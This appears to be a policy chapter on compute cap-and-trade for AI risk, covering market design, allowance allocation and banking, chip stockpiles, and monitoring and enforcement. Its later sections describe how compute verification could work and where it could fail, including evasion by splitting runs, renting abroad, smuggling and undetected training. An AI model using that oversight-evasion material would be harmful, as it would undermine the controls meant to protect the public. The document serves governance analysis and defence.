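The choice between one market and several depends on nearly the same formula. Montero (2001), in *Multipollutant Markets*, asks when a regulator should let firms exchange permits for different pollutants. In Santiago, for example, a factory might use permits for nitrogen oxides to cover its emissions of fine particles. If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, it could issue the right number of permits for each pollutant, and exchanges between them would add nothing. Under uncertainty, exchanges give firms more flexibility but leave the regulator unsure how much of each pollutant firms will emit.

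Montero finds that the regulator should join the markets, at suitable exchange rates, if marginal costs are steeper than marginal benefits. Otherwise it should keep them apart. In the simplest case, the two markets have the same slopes and independent cost shocks of the same size, and everyone complies. The advantage of joining them is then

σ²(B'' + C'')/(2C''²)

This is Weitzman's expression again, so the earlier numbers apply. Joining the markets produces a gain of 0.5 if B'' is −1 and a loss of 4 if B'' is −10.

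Two AI risks are unlikely to have the same slopes. If only the benefit slopes differ, the same algebra applies with the average of the two in place of B''. For example, if cyber harm has a slope of −1 and biological harm a slope of −10, the average is −5.5 and joining the markets loses 1.75. A threshold in one risk can therefore be enough reason to keep the markets separate, even if the other risk rises smoothly.

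The gain from a joint market also shrinks if the same shocks affect both risks. If a rise in demand for AI makes every safeguard more expensive by the same amount, developers have no reason to shift effort from one risk to the other, and a joint market has no advantage over separate ones.

Weak enforcement makes joining less attractive. Montero measures enforcement by γ, the share of would-be cheats who are complying at any given time because inspectors recently caught them. With full enforcement, γ is 1. The advantage of joining becomes

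γσ²((2 − γ)B'' + C'')/(2C''²)

so the regulator should join the markets only if marginal cost is more than 2 − γ times as steep as marginal benefit. Suppose that C'' is 2 and B'' is −1.5. With full enforcement, joining gains 0.25. If γ is 0.5, marginal cost has to be at least 1.5 times as steep, but it is only 1.33 times as steep, so joining the markets makes things slightly worse.

Weak enforcement already makes a cap flexible. When cuts become more expensive, more firms cheat, so real activity rises and firms spend less on cutting it. The extra flexibility of a joint market is therefore worth less. The same formula applies to the choice between permits and a tax, so weak enforcement also reduces the advantage of a tax. Cheating is still undesirable, and a regulator that can improve its inspections should do so before redesigning its markets.

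Montero's condition leaves out thin markets, which a Cato Institute article on air pollution gives as a reason to prefer fixed exchange rates to separate markets. It also leaves out a third option, a separate tax on each risk. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, tradable quantities are never the most efficient instrument if the benefits of controlling each good are independent. For example, with the numbers above, if B'' is −1, joining two markets gains 0.5 over fixed quantities, but taxing each risk gains 1 in total, 0.5 per risk. If B'' is −10, fixed quantities beat both, so a joint market is second best in either case. Trade makes more sense between close substitutes, such as two developers' contributions to the same risk. The paper applies this reasoning to banking too, since allowances for two different years are also different goods.

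### A cost shock in the two-risk example

In the original example, each unit of biological risk did 3 units of harm and each unit of cyber risk did 1. Developers cut biological risk by 30 units and cyber risk by 10, at a total cost of 500. Suppose cutting biological risk turns out to cost twice as much as the regulator expected.

With fixed baskets, developers still cut biological risk by 30 units and cyber risk by 10, and the cost rises to 950. Under a single allowance, they cut biological risk by about 27.3 units and cyber risk by 18.2, at a cost of about 909. Both designs avoid 100 units of harm according to the official weights. The single allowance costs about 41 less and leaves 2.7 more units of biological risk and 8.2 fewer of cyber risk.

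That exchange is worth making only if the missing 2.7 units of biological reduction aren't much more important than the weights imply. Suppose that avoiding a unit of harm is worth 10, which is what the last unit avoided cost before the shock. The single allowance is then better as long as a unit of biological risk does less than 4.5 units of harm. It remains better if the regulator underestimates biological harm by less than a third, but the estimates for AI could easily be further off. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risk differed by a factor of about 100.

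A threshold would change the comparison again. If a pandemic becomes possible once biological risk passes 72 units, the risk stays below that threshold under fixed baskets, at 70 units, but exceeds it under the single allowance, at 72.7.

The table adds a tax of 10 for each unit of estimated harm, or 30 per unit of biological risk and 10 per unit of cyber risk. Each cell gives the harm avoided, then the cost of cutting.

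| What the regulator got wrong | Separate caps | Single allowance | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 for 500 | 100 for 500 | 100 for 500 |
| Biological cuts cost twice as much | 100 for 950 | 100 for 909 | 55 for 275 |
| Biological risk does 6 units of harm, not 3 | 190 for 500 | 190 for 500 | 190 for 500 |
| Both | 190 for 950 | 182 for 909 | 100 for 275 |

Under separate caps, developers bear all of the uncertainty about costs, because they must make the same cuts whatever they cost. Under a tax, the uncertainty falls mainly on the public, which gets less protection when cuts are expensive. Under a single allowance, the two groups share it, since developers pay most of the extra cost while the public faces a different mix of risks. Under a collar, developers bear moderate cost shocks, and the public bears part of the larger ones.

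Under all three designs, the public bears the risk that the regulator has misjudged the harm. If biological risk is twice as harmful as the regulator believed, the ideal cut doubles to 60 units, but developers cut the same amount as they would if the regulator had been right. Better research on the danger or a quick way to revise the rules would help, but choosing a different design wouldn't.

Uncertainty about the weights matters most under a single allowance. To set separate caps or taxes, the regulator also has to compare biological and cyber harm, and if nothing else goes wrong, the same mistake leads to the same cuts under every design. But under a single allowance, the mistaken weight applies again each time developers shift their efforts between risks. In the last row, they give up 2.7 units of biological reduction for 8.2 units of cyber reduction. Since each biological unit actually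 does 6 units of harm, this exchange adds about 8 units of harm, worth 82, to save 41.

The ranking of the three designs depends on whether the two errors occur together. If only costs are higher than expected, the tax has a net benefit of 275, compared with 91 for the single allowance and 50 for separate caps. If costs and harm are both higher, separate caps have the largest net benefit at 950, compared with 909 for the single allowance and 725 for the tax. A regulator that expects the most useful AI systems to also be the most dangerous should give more weight to the second case.

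## Issuing, allocating and saving allowances

In the first example, the regulator gave developers A and B 70 free allowances each. It could have auctioned all 140 instead. A would still have used 55 units and B 85, and an allowance would still have cost 45, because a developer that uses a free allowance gives up the 45 it could have sold it for. But the auction would have raised 140 × 45 = 6,300 for the government, more than four times the 1,350 that the cuts cost. With free allocation the developers keep the 6,300, so they may care more about how the regulator hands out allowances than about how cheaply they can cut.

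### Auctions, past use and benchmarks

Free allocation leads to the same use of compute as an auction only if developers can't get more free allowances by changing what they do. One common rule, known as grandfathering, bases each company's allocation on its past use:

Aᵢ = γ × Hᵢ

Here Hᵢ is what company i used in some earlier period and γ is a fraction that the regulator lowers over time. For A and B, H was 100 and γ was 0.7. A company can't change its past use, so the rule doesn't distort its choices once the scheme is running, but it can distort them beforehand. If developers know next year will be the base year, each extra unit they use that year will earn them 0.7 allowances, worth 31.5 at a price of 45, in every later year that the regulator keeps the same base. So the base period has to end before anyone expects a scheme.

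Grandfathering puts new firms at a disadvantage. A start-up has no history, so it must buy every allowance, while A and B each receive allowances worth 3,150 for free. Running one more unit costs all three the same, but the start-up needs cash to buy its allowances, while the other two can spend their windfall on chips. Choosing a base year is also awkward in an industry that grows as fast as AI, because it rewards whichever companies were large at the time. An auction treats old and new firms alike and raises money the government can spend, for example on the dividend in *AI 2040*.

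Under the other common rule, benchmarking, the allocation follows what a company produces:

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

For a steelworks, Oᵢ is tonnes of steel and B is the carbon dioxide per tonne that the regulator treats as the standard. According to Bornstein and Bedi, the EU bases its standard on the most efficient 10% in each product area. Cᵢ is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise for companies that might move abroad or lower for those that abuse their market power. Under this method, the government gets no revenue, and a new firm receives allowances as soon as it produces something.

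Governments give allowances away mainly to prevent leakage. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) puts free allocation since 2013 at 9.2 billion allowances and auctions at 8.8 billion. Industry can also bargain over the benchmarks used to set free allocation. After an update reduced the free allocation for heat and fuel, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed in November 2026 to provide about 121 million more free allowances by 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*).

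### Bornstein and Bedi's result

Bornstein and Bedi want benchmarks for AI too, because they fear that developers would move abroad if they had to buy their allowances. They call this AI leakage. Their scheme would cap the power that companies use to serve users. They estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion prompts a day use about 850 megawatt-hours of electricity and cause about 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions. Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, but emissions from AI are still rising because people use it more. Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek as evidence that scarcity makes companies efficient. The company had limited access to the best American chips and found ways to match leading models with much less computing.

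Their proof concerns a company that runs x operations a year. More operations improve its model, but with diminishing returns, so they set the loss from poor performance at 1/xᵏ, where k is positive. Each operation costs a. The company chooses x to minimise the sum of the two, 1/xᵏ + ax, which gives

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now suppose that the company receives enough allowances for F operations and can buy or sell more at a price of b per operation. Each operation costs it a, plus the b it could have earned by selling the allowance, so it runs

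x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, use falls from 10 to 7.07. F doesn't appear in the answer because a fixed allocation changes the company's wealth but not the cost of its next operation. A tax of b per operation would reduce use by the same amount.

Bornstein and Bedi also find that a company can gain from a scheme if F is large enough. In this example, the sum of its loss and its costs is 0.2 without a scheme. If F is 10, the company runs 7.07 operations, sells the other 2.93 allowances and lowers the sum to 0.183. But companies can't all gain in this way. If they are all alike and each receives 10, all want to sell and none wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and they all go back to running 10. To hold them to 7.07, the regulator has to issue only 7.07 allowances each, which leaves none to sell and raises the sum to 0.212 for every company. The proof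 doesn't account for this because it takes the price as given. A scheme may still be worth that increase for the sake of lower emissions, which the formula leaves out.

### When more computing earns more allowances

A more serious problem is that the proof treats F as fixed, while the proposed allocation rule does not. Bornstein and Bedi would count a company's operations as its output and set the benchmark as an amount of power per operation. A company that runs x operations would then receive xBC allowances. If it needs E units of power for each operation, they cover xBC/E operations. Bornstein and Bedi don't work out what this does to their result, but it takes only one substitution in their own model. Each operation now uses up one operation's worth of allowances and earns BC/E of one, so its net cost is

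a + b(1 − BC/E)

If C is 1, a company that beats the benchmark has a BC/E above 1 and a net cost below a, so it will compute more than it would with no scheme. Throughout the table, k and C are 1, and a and b are 0.01.

| Power per operation, compared with the benchmark | Net cost of an operation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% more | 0.012 | 9.13 |
| Equal | 0.01 | 10 |
| 20% less | 0.0075 | 11.55 |
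| 50% less | 0 | No limit |

With a fixed allocation, all four companies would run 7.07. In the last row, the allowances earned by an operation cover the full cost of running it, so the company could run operations that nobody needs at no cost. If the company beat the benchmark by any more, it would profit from them.

The scheme may still save some energy because work moves to efficient companies. Suppose the first and third companies in the table are the whole market and allowances cost 0.01 per unit of power, with the benchmark as the unit. The efficient company then runs 11.18 operations and the other runs 8.94, and one sells exactly as many allowances as the other needs. Together they run 20.12 operations, up from the previous 20, but use about 2% less power. With fixed allocations, a price of only 0.00035 would have saved as much power.

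Economists who study carbon markets call this kind of rule output-based allocation. They describe it as a charge on emissions combined with a subsidy for output. The charge gives a steelworks a reason to make each tonne more cleanly. Governments often want the subsidy as well, because it keeps the steelworks from closing and moving production abroad. Output-based allocation suits a policy on AI's energy use fairly well, since companies would still gain from more efficient chips and cooling. In a policy meant to limit computing, the subsidy works against that aim by rewarding companies for computing more.

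It also means the scheme has no real cap, since the number of allowances grows with the number of operations. Bornstein and Bedi find the same fault in credit programmes. A regulator could restore the cap by lowering C for everyone until the allocations fit a fixed total, but companies would then compete for shares of that total by computing more.

Measuring output in operations has another drawback. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to handle a typical query. A company that halved that number would also halve the allowances it received for each query. DeepSeek's savings were largely of this kind, so the rule gives little reward for the type of efficiency that Bornstein and Bedi hold up as an example. Counting answers instead would reward it, but companies could then earn extra allowances by splitting one answer into several.

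Basing the allocation on earlier output would delay these effects without removing them, because operations run this year would still earn allowances later. The EU uses a two-year rolling average. If the average covers the two previous years, a company that doubles its computing every year receives allowances for only 37.5% of its current operations, even if it exactly meets the benchmark. A start-up that grows fivefold every year receives them for only 12%, although the scheme is supposed to help small companies catch up.

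### Buying allowances to keep a rival out

A dominant developer can use the allowance market to keep competitors out as well as to make a profit. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from a product that nobody else offers. If a start-up enters, competition lowers prices and each company earns 40. The start-up would pay up to 40 for the allowances it needs, but the incumbent would pay up to 60 to keep it from getting them. In an auction, the incumbent would outbid the start-up even if it had no use for the allowances.

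Buying allowances to keep a start-up out can be worthwhile for an incumbent because competition reduces total profit, in this example from 100 to 80. The strategy works less well with several incumbents. If three of them would each lose 20 from the start-up's entry, none will pay more than 20 on its own, and the start-up can outbid any of them unless they act together. An incumbent also has to buy again whenever another start-up appears. Unused allowances leave total computing below the cap, so a regulator concerned only with the total might not object, but one that also cares about competition would.

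A regulator can limit how many allowances one company may hold, set some aside for new firms, or make allowances expire. Each of these has drawbacks. For example, if three developers do 90% of the computing, a holding limit of 25% will shift at least 15% of the allowances to companies that would otherwise have used fewer, or leave those allowances unused. Bornstein and Bedi would punish monopolistic behaviour by lowering a company's assistance factor, but this only works if allowances are allocated for free.

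They also expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling surplus allowances to larger ones. The income could keep a start-up in business, but every sale gives a competitor the right to do more computing. Allowances that can't be resold, or cheap access to chips, might do more to help start-ups build their own products.

### When the highest bidder isn't the safest

Another objection to auctions is that they give allowances to whoever expects the most profit, who may not be the least likely to cause a disaster. Suppose a regulator auctions a permit for one large training run. Developer X expects to earn $10 billion from it, with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. Developer Y expects to earn $8 billion, with a 0.1% chance of causing the same catastrophe. If neither has to pay for the catastrophe, X can outbid Y. But X's expected harm is $10 billion, which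 cancels out its profit, whereas Y's is $1 billion, so Y's run would have been worth $7 billion after subtracting the harm.

The auction also favours more confident developers. If two developers have the same technology, the one that worries more about the danger will plan to spend more on safeguards, or expect more delays, and so bid less. Free allocation doesn't solve this, because if the more worried developer received the permit free, the other could still buy it at a price that suits them both.

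The objection is weaker when the risks are similar. Expected profit is then a rough sign of how useful people will find the system, and an auction puts scarce compute to its most valuable use. Where the risks differ, the regulator can require more allowances for riskier runs, as Christoph proposes. If X's run needed ten allowances and Y's needed one, X would bid at most $1 billion for each and Y up to $8 billion, so Y would win. This remedy depends on how well evaluators can tell X's risk from Y's. A cruder remedy is to admit only developers that meet a safety standard, which would keep out the least safe bidders but wouldn't favour the safer of two that pass.

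### The surplus in the EU carbon market

The regulator must also decide whether companies can save unused allowances for later (banking) or use future allowances early (borrowing). The EU's carbon market shows why banking is attractive. In its first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued more allowances than companies needed, and because companies couldn't carry the surplus into the next phase, the price fell almost to zero.

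From 2008 companies could save allowances, which gave a surplus some value. But governments had set the cap before the financial crisis reduced industrial output, and by 2012 companies had also handed in about 1.1 billion credits from projects abroad in place of allowances. By the end of that year they had saved 1.75 billion allowances. The surplus was still keeping the price well below €10 a tonne in 2015, when the EU decided to create a reserve to absorb it, according to Budín (2026), in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*.

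The reserve has operated since 2019. Each year the European Commission calculates the surplus and a formula determines how much to change future auctions:

| Surplus | Change to auctions over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withdraw 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withdraw the amount above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Add 100 million from the reserve |

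The surplus was 1,148 million allowances at the end of 2024, so the reserve took in 24% of it, or about 276 million. At the end of 2025 the surplus was 1,023 million, so 190 million will go into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) notes that the surplus had dropped below a key threshold for the first time.

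An early surplus can last a long time. By 2012, companies had saved 1.75 billion allowances and credits. Between 2013 and 2025, they emitted about 726 million tonnes more than the new ones on the market covered, and they used their savings to make up the difference. By the end of 2025, more than half of the 1.75 billion was left.

Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million, more than 3 billion so far. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop the cancellations, as part of a response to high energy prices. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* reported a compromise in October that would keep them but raise the limit to 700 million. Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reported that the European Parliament approved the compromise on 24 November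 by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, and that national governments still had to formally adopt it. A reserve that runs on a formula can therefore still be unpredictable, because politicians can change the formula.

### Saved compute

Banking is fairly harmless for carbon dioxide, since a tonne warms the planet by about the same amount whether a company emits it this year or in three years. But better algorithms make each operation of compute more powerful over time. Suppose the cap is 100 units a year, algorithms improve threefold each year, and developers save 30 units in each of the first three years. In the fourth year they can use 190 units, each of which does 27 times as much as it did in the first. Their effective compute is then 5,130 first-year units, instead of the 2,700 that the annual cap would have allowed without banking. If one developer buys up the savings, it can put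 most of the extra compute into a single training run.

A cap that shrinks to offset better algorithms makes the problem worse. In the same example, the cap would fall from 100 to 33, then 11, then 3.7. Thirty units saved in the first year would be eight times the fourth year's cap.

Developers would have a strong reason to save allowances, because they would expect the price to rise as the cap shrinks. If the price looked likely to rise faster than other investments, they would buy allowances and hold them, which would raise the price now and lower it later. The regulator might plan for use to fall by two-thirds a year, but if developers could save allowances without limit, they would spread their use much more evenly. They would perform fewer operations than the cap allows at first and far more later, when each operation is most powerful.

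One solution is to shrink saved allowances at the rate algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, 30 units saved in the first year would cover only 1.1 units in the fourth. The regulator would again have to estimate that rate. It could avoid this by not letting developers save allowances. But developers would then rush to use spare allowances before they expired, and the price could collapse in any year with a surplus, as it did in the first phase of Europe's carbon market. A grace period of a month or two might prevent most of the rush without letting a large stock build up.

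If developers could borrow allowances from future years, one that believes it is close to a decisive lead could use several years' worth at once. The regulator might never collect the debt, because the developer could go bankrupt or become too powerful to punish. Every indebted developer would also have reason to lobby for a looser cap. Large AI harms may arrive suddenly and can't be undone, so a regulator has little reason to allow more borrowing than is needed to correct small measurement errors.

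### Changing the cap

Europe's reserve would react too slowly for an AI cap. It uses the surplus at the end of one year to set withdrawals that finish 20 months later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a computing operation becomes more than six times as powerful in that time.

Existing holders will resist any cut that makes their allowances cover less than they paid for. A regulator could avoid this by selling percentages of the cap instead of fixed amounts, as some fisheries do with their annual catch. A developer with 10% of the cap could use 14 units when the cap is 140 and 5 units if the regulator lowers it to 50, and nobody would have to buy back or cancel allowances. But developers planning a long training run would bear more of the uncertainty about future caps, and might finish the run early if they expected a cut.

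Developers will save fewer allowances if they think the regulator may cancel saved allowances after an accident, and this reduces the possible surge. But if they can see a cancellation coming, they will use their saved allowances before it happens, so the regulator would have to announce the cancellation and put it into effect on the same day.

### Accumulated chips

None of these rules stops companies from accumulating chips. A cap on use lets companies keep idle chips, and a production cap that rises every year, like the one in *AI 2040*, lets the stock grow quickly. If the scheme collapses, companies can use all their chips without allowances.

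In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates how much faster AI could then improve. Plan A pauses progress in algorithms from about 2030 while the stock of compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, ten times as much compute makes a self-reinforcing improvement in AI about five times as fast. The 100-fold growth by 2033 would therefore make it 25 times as fast, and the 10,000-fold growth by 2040 about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and a day in 2040.

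The plan also creates other reserves. Companies must publish their algorithms, including those that governments consider too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try this. Davidson worries that this makes the pause unstable, because a country that fears a rival's secret project may start its own first.

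The AI Futures Project's answer is that a collapse should lead to the destruction of the new data centres, which depends on the United States and China each having the other's data centres within reach. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and depend on messages from the United States.

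Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation and destroy the chips within days, but his main worry is that governments wouldn't go through with it. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent the United States from rebuilding quickly, so both countries would lose most of their physical economies. China might also end up further behind, because the plan lets each country keep its older chips in storage, and the United States has far more of these. Mutual destruction would take China from about half of America's compute to a tenth.

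One commenter on a forum copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that extra compute can't speed up everything, because some experiments take a fixed time to produce results. If such waiting makes up 5% of a year's progress, no amount of compute can fit that progress into less than about 18 days. The estimate for 2040 would then rise from a day to about 19 days, and the one for 2033 from two weeks to about a month, but governments would still have very little time to respond.

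Davidson tentatively prefers to begin by banning new chips and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could bring more compute online later if that turned out to be safer, whereas scrapping existing chips would be very hard. But better algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, and they may produce models that reason in a form people can't read. Under an allowance scheme, his approach would mean issuing almost no permits for new chips in the early years, instead of letting production grow fourfold each year.

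## Monitoring and enforcement

Take a developer that buys a million allowances, each good for one hour on an H100 chip. It rents 1,000 of these chips from a cloud company for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and then hands the allowances in. The regulator can check the purchase and the surrender by keeping an electronic account for each company. The computing in between is harder to check, because an inspector has to establish four things:

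- Who owns the chips, and what type they are, since a newer chip may count as several H100s.
- Where the chips are, so that somebody can go and look at them.
- What they computed. A count of hours is enough if every hour needs one allowance. If the number depends on the activity or its risk, the inspector also has to know what the chips were doing.
- Which developer answers for the work. The cloud company's customer might be a subsidiary, or a shell company renting for someone else. One solution is to make the data centre owe the allowances unless it names a customer that has them, which gives cloud companies a reason to find out who their customers are.

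### What a regulator could use today

Most makers of AI chips already give each chip a serial number, according to *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate compute governance. For a registry, the numbers would also have to be hard to remove or forge. Otherwise, a company could move the label from a declared chip to an undeclared one. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration told chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on customers and have an outside laboratory test their chips. These rules were part of a policy of selling some chips to China. A general registry was still a proposal in August, when the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended one.

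Location checks are at a similar stage. The American government's AI Action Plan recommended them in July 2025, but TrendForce's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Launches* (2025) described the details as unclear. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress was urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require them.

Outsiders can already find large data centres, but they can't measure them precisely. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000. Over a year, those 8,000 H100-equivalents would provide 70 million chip-hours, enough for ten of the 10²⁵-operation runs described earlier.

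Cloud companies have better figures, since they often bill customers by the chip-hour, but a bill doesn't show what the customer computed. The Biden administration's scrapped export rules would have made data-centre companies report regularly on where their advanced chips were, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. A developer that owns its chips gets no such bill, so a regulator would have to rely on company logs, inspections and the threat of prosecution. The Institute for Progress thinks this may be enough to enforce rules within one country without any new technology, but expects that a reliable international agreement made today would need much more intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

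### Proving what a chip computed

Several tools could let an inspector check a workload without seeing a company's secrets. The Institute for Progress describes four:

- Meters record a data centre's power draw and similar signals, from which an auditor can infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure chips produce cryptographic evidence of how their owner has used them. This would build on Nvidia's existing Confidential Computing system.
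- Spot checks re-run a small sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.
- An AI inspector reads confidential records, reports only whether the company kept to the rules and then wipes its memory.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) adds a fifth, attaching a tap to every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. The tap computes a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor can later demand the data behind a hash and have a secure facility check it. This is meant to make it infeasible to do undeclared work and secretly send the results out through those wires.

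None of these tools is mature. The Institute for Progress says most of the promising ones don't yet exist as working prototypes, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people work on them. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's proposal, allows one to two years to get the technology ready. That seems optimistic for equipment that has to withstand attack by a rival government. The Institute for Progress wants contests in which teams win prizes for cheating without getting caught.

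Training may be the hardest workload to check. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* argues that each step of a training run depends on earlier steps, so an auditor can't re-run a sample without using a lot of compute.

### How large the penalty has to be

A firm that runs one unit without an allowance saves the allowance price, P. If the regulator catches it with probability d and fines it F, cheating pays on average when

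P > d × F.

At a price of 10 and a detection chance of 0.2, the penalty must therefore be at least 50 per unit. If the firm also has to buy the missing allowance once the regulator catches it, a fine of 40 is enough. The minimum penalty rises with the price, so at the two-developer example's price of 45 it would be 225.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses this condition to argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect. A cheat has to get past every check every time, so inspectors can combine several weak ones. The commenter on the other proposal objects that this works only if a flag really means cheating. Suppose each check catches 20% of cheats but also flags 2% of honest firms. If the regulator fines every firm it flags, it will fine some honest ones too, so the penalty has to be at least P/(d − f), where f is the chance of a false alarm. The table assumes the price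 is 10 and the checks are independent.

| Number of checks | Cheats flagged | Honest firms flagged | Lowest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 56 |
| 5 | 67% | 10% | 17 |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 14 |
| 20 | 99% | 33% | 15 |

Beyond about a dozen checks, each new one raises the false-alarm rate more than it raises the detection rate. Even with a single check, if 1% of firms cheat, the regulator would wrongly flag about ten firms for every cheater it caught. The regulator should therefore investigate flagged firms before fining them, which makes enforcement slower.

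Slow enforcement is acceptable for pollution, where a few undetected violations add a little to the total and a fine can come later, but not for AI if one illegal training run could cause a catastrophe. Setting the fine by what the firm gains leaves out the harm to everyone else, and the fine deters only firms that correctly estimate their odds of being caught. Inspectors have to find such a dangerous run early enough to stop it.

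The condition also fails when the fine needed to deter a firm is more than the firm could pay, a limit that also weakens liability. Suppose a firm with assets of $5 billion expects to gain $2 billion from an illegal run. If the chance of detection is 20%, a fine that took all its assets would deter only gains of up to $1 billion. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to 40%, or to about 29% if it could also confiscate the gain. Because no regulator would permit the run, the firm compares the fine with the profit from the run, not with the price of allowances.

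Governments can't fine each other, so the penalty for a country is retaliation or the end of the agreement. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rivals that repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. The game ends when one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human mental work. Fear of a catastrophe that would hurt both countries deters some cheating, but a government that mainly wants to build AGI first will comply only if it expects its rival to detect a violation. As AGI seems closer, less time remains to punish violations, so the threat of punishment deters less. The model also implies that a government must be able to monitor its own AI industry before it can prove its compliance to a rival.

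### Ways around a cap

If every chip-hour counts, a developer doesn't save allowances by dividing a run among several data centres. Dividing it helps only when the rules depend on size, as they do under Christoph's multiplier for high-stakes runs or if small clusters are exempt. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of the treaty proposed by If Anyone Builds It, sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about 50 years to do 10²⁵ operations, so an evader would have to link hundreds of small clusters. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. An exemption this small is therefore hard to exploit, until better algorithms make small clusters more dangerous.

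A developer can also move its computing abroad without moving any staff or chips. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House claims that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A country with a cap could require its own developers to hand in allowances for computing they rent abroad, but it would need the foreign cloud company's records to check their reports. Foreign developers would remain outside the cap unless they wanted to sell in that country.

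Undeclared facilities are the hardest form of evasion to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or were missing by the end of 2025. It estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million were smuggled to China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

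Plan A, the agreement in *AI 2040*, relies on the United States and China working together to track chips much better. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries audit. Large sites are easy to find, and chipmakers' customer records should help locate most of the remaining chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips. But customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips, because smugglers have a strong incentive to falsify them.

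If the estimate is right, the missing 1.5% of China's chips at the end of 2025 would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in ten days. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's compute would need more than a decade to reach self-reinforcing improvement in AI. A larger hidden stock or a breakthrough in algorithms would shorten that time.

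### When higher costs backfire

Even a scheme that catches every violation can push people towards AI that nobody monitors. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between governed and ungoverned access based on their relative costs. In the model, raising the cost of access can steer users as intended, have little effect, or make uncontrolled proliferation worse. RAND's summary doesn't give the conditions for each outcome, but a simpler calculation shows how a cap could backfire.

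Say that the allowance price makes a monitored AI service more expensive and some customers leave. A share s of them switch to a downloaded model without safeguards, and the others give up on the task. If unmonitored use does h times as much harm as monitored use, total harm rises when

s × h > 1.

If unmonitored use is five times as harmful as monitored use, the price rise increases total harm when more than a fifth of the customers who leave switch to unmonitored use. This is a bigger danger for a cap on serving users than for a cap on frontier training, since few people can train a frontier model in secret. A government can reduce switching by making unmonitored access harder or by requiring few allowances for low-risk services.

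Unmonitored access also tends to get cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) models each actor as comparing the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more actors decide to acquire the capability. A policy that raises the cost deters only those for whom the value barely exceeds it, so the policy has to keep getting stricter to have the same effect.

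### Ordinary regulation or dangerous power

Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they are running the code they claim. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips at any time. Several critics called this a global panopticon.

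*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, whose writer contributed to Plan A, replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record sales in a database that doctors can read. Despite these controls, a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. The writer concedes that the system causes a great deal of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, and guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to the 95th.

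Ordinary computers would be exempt at first. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign those chips so they can't train AI.

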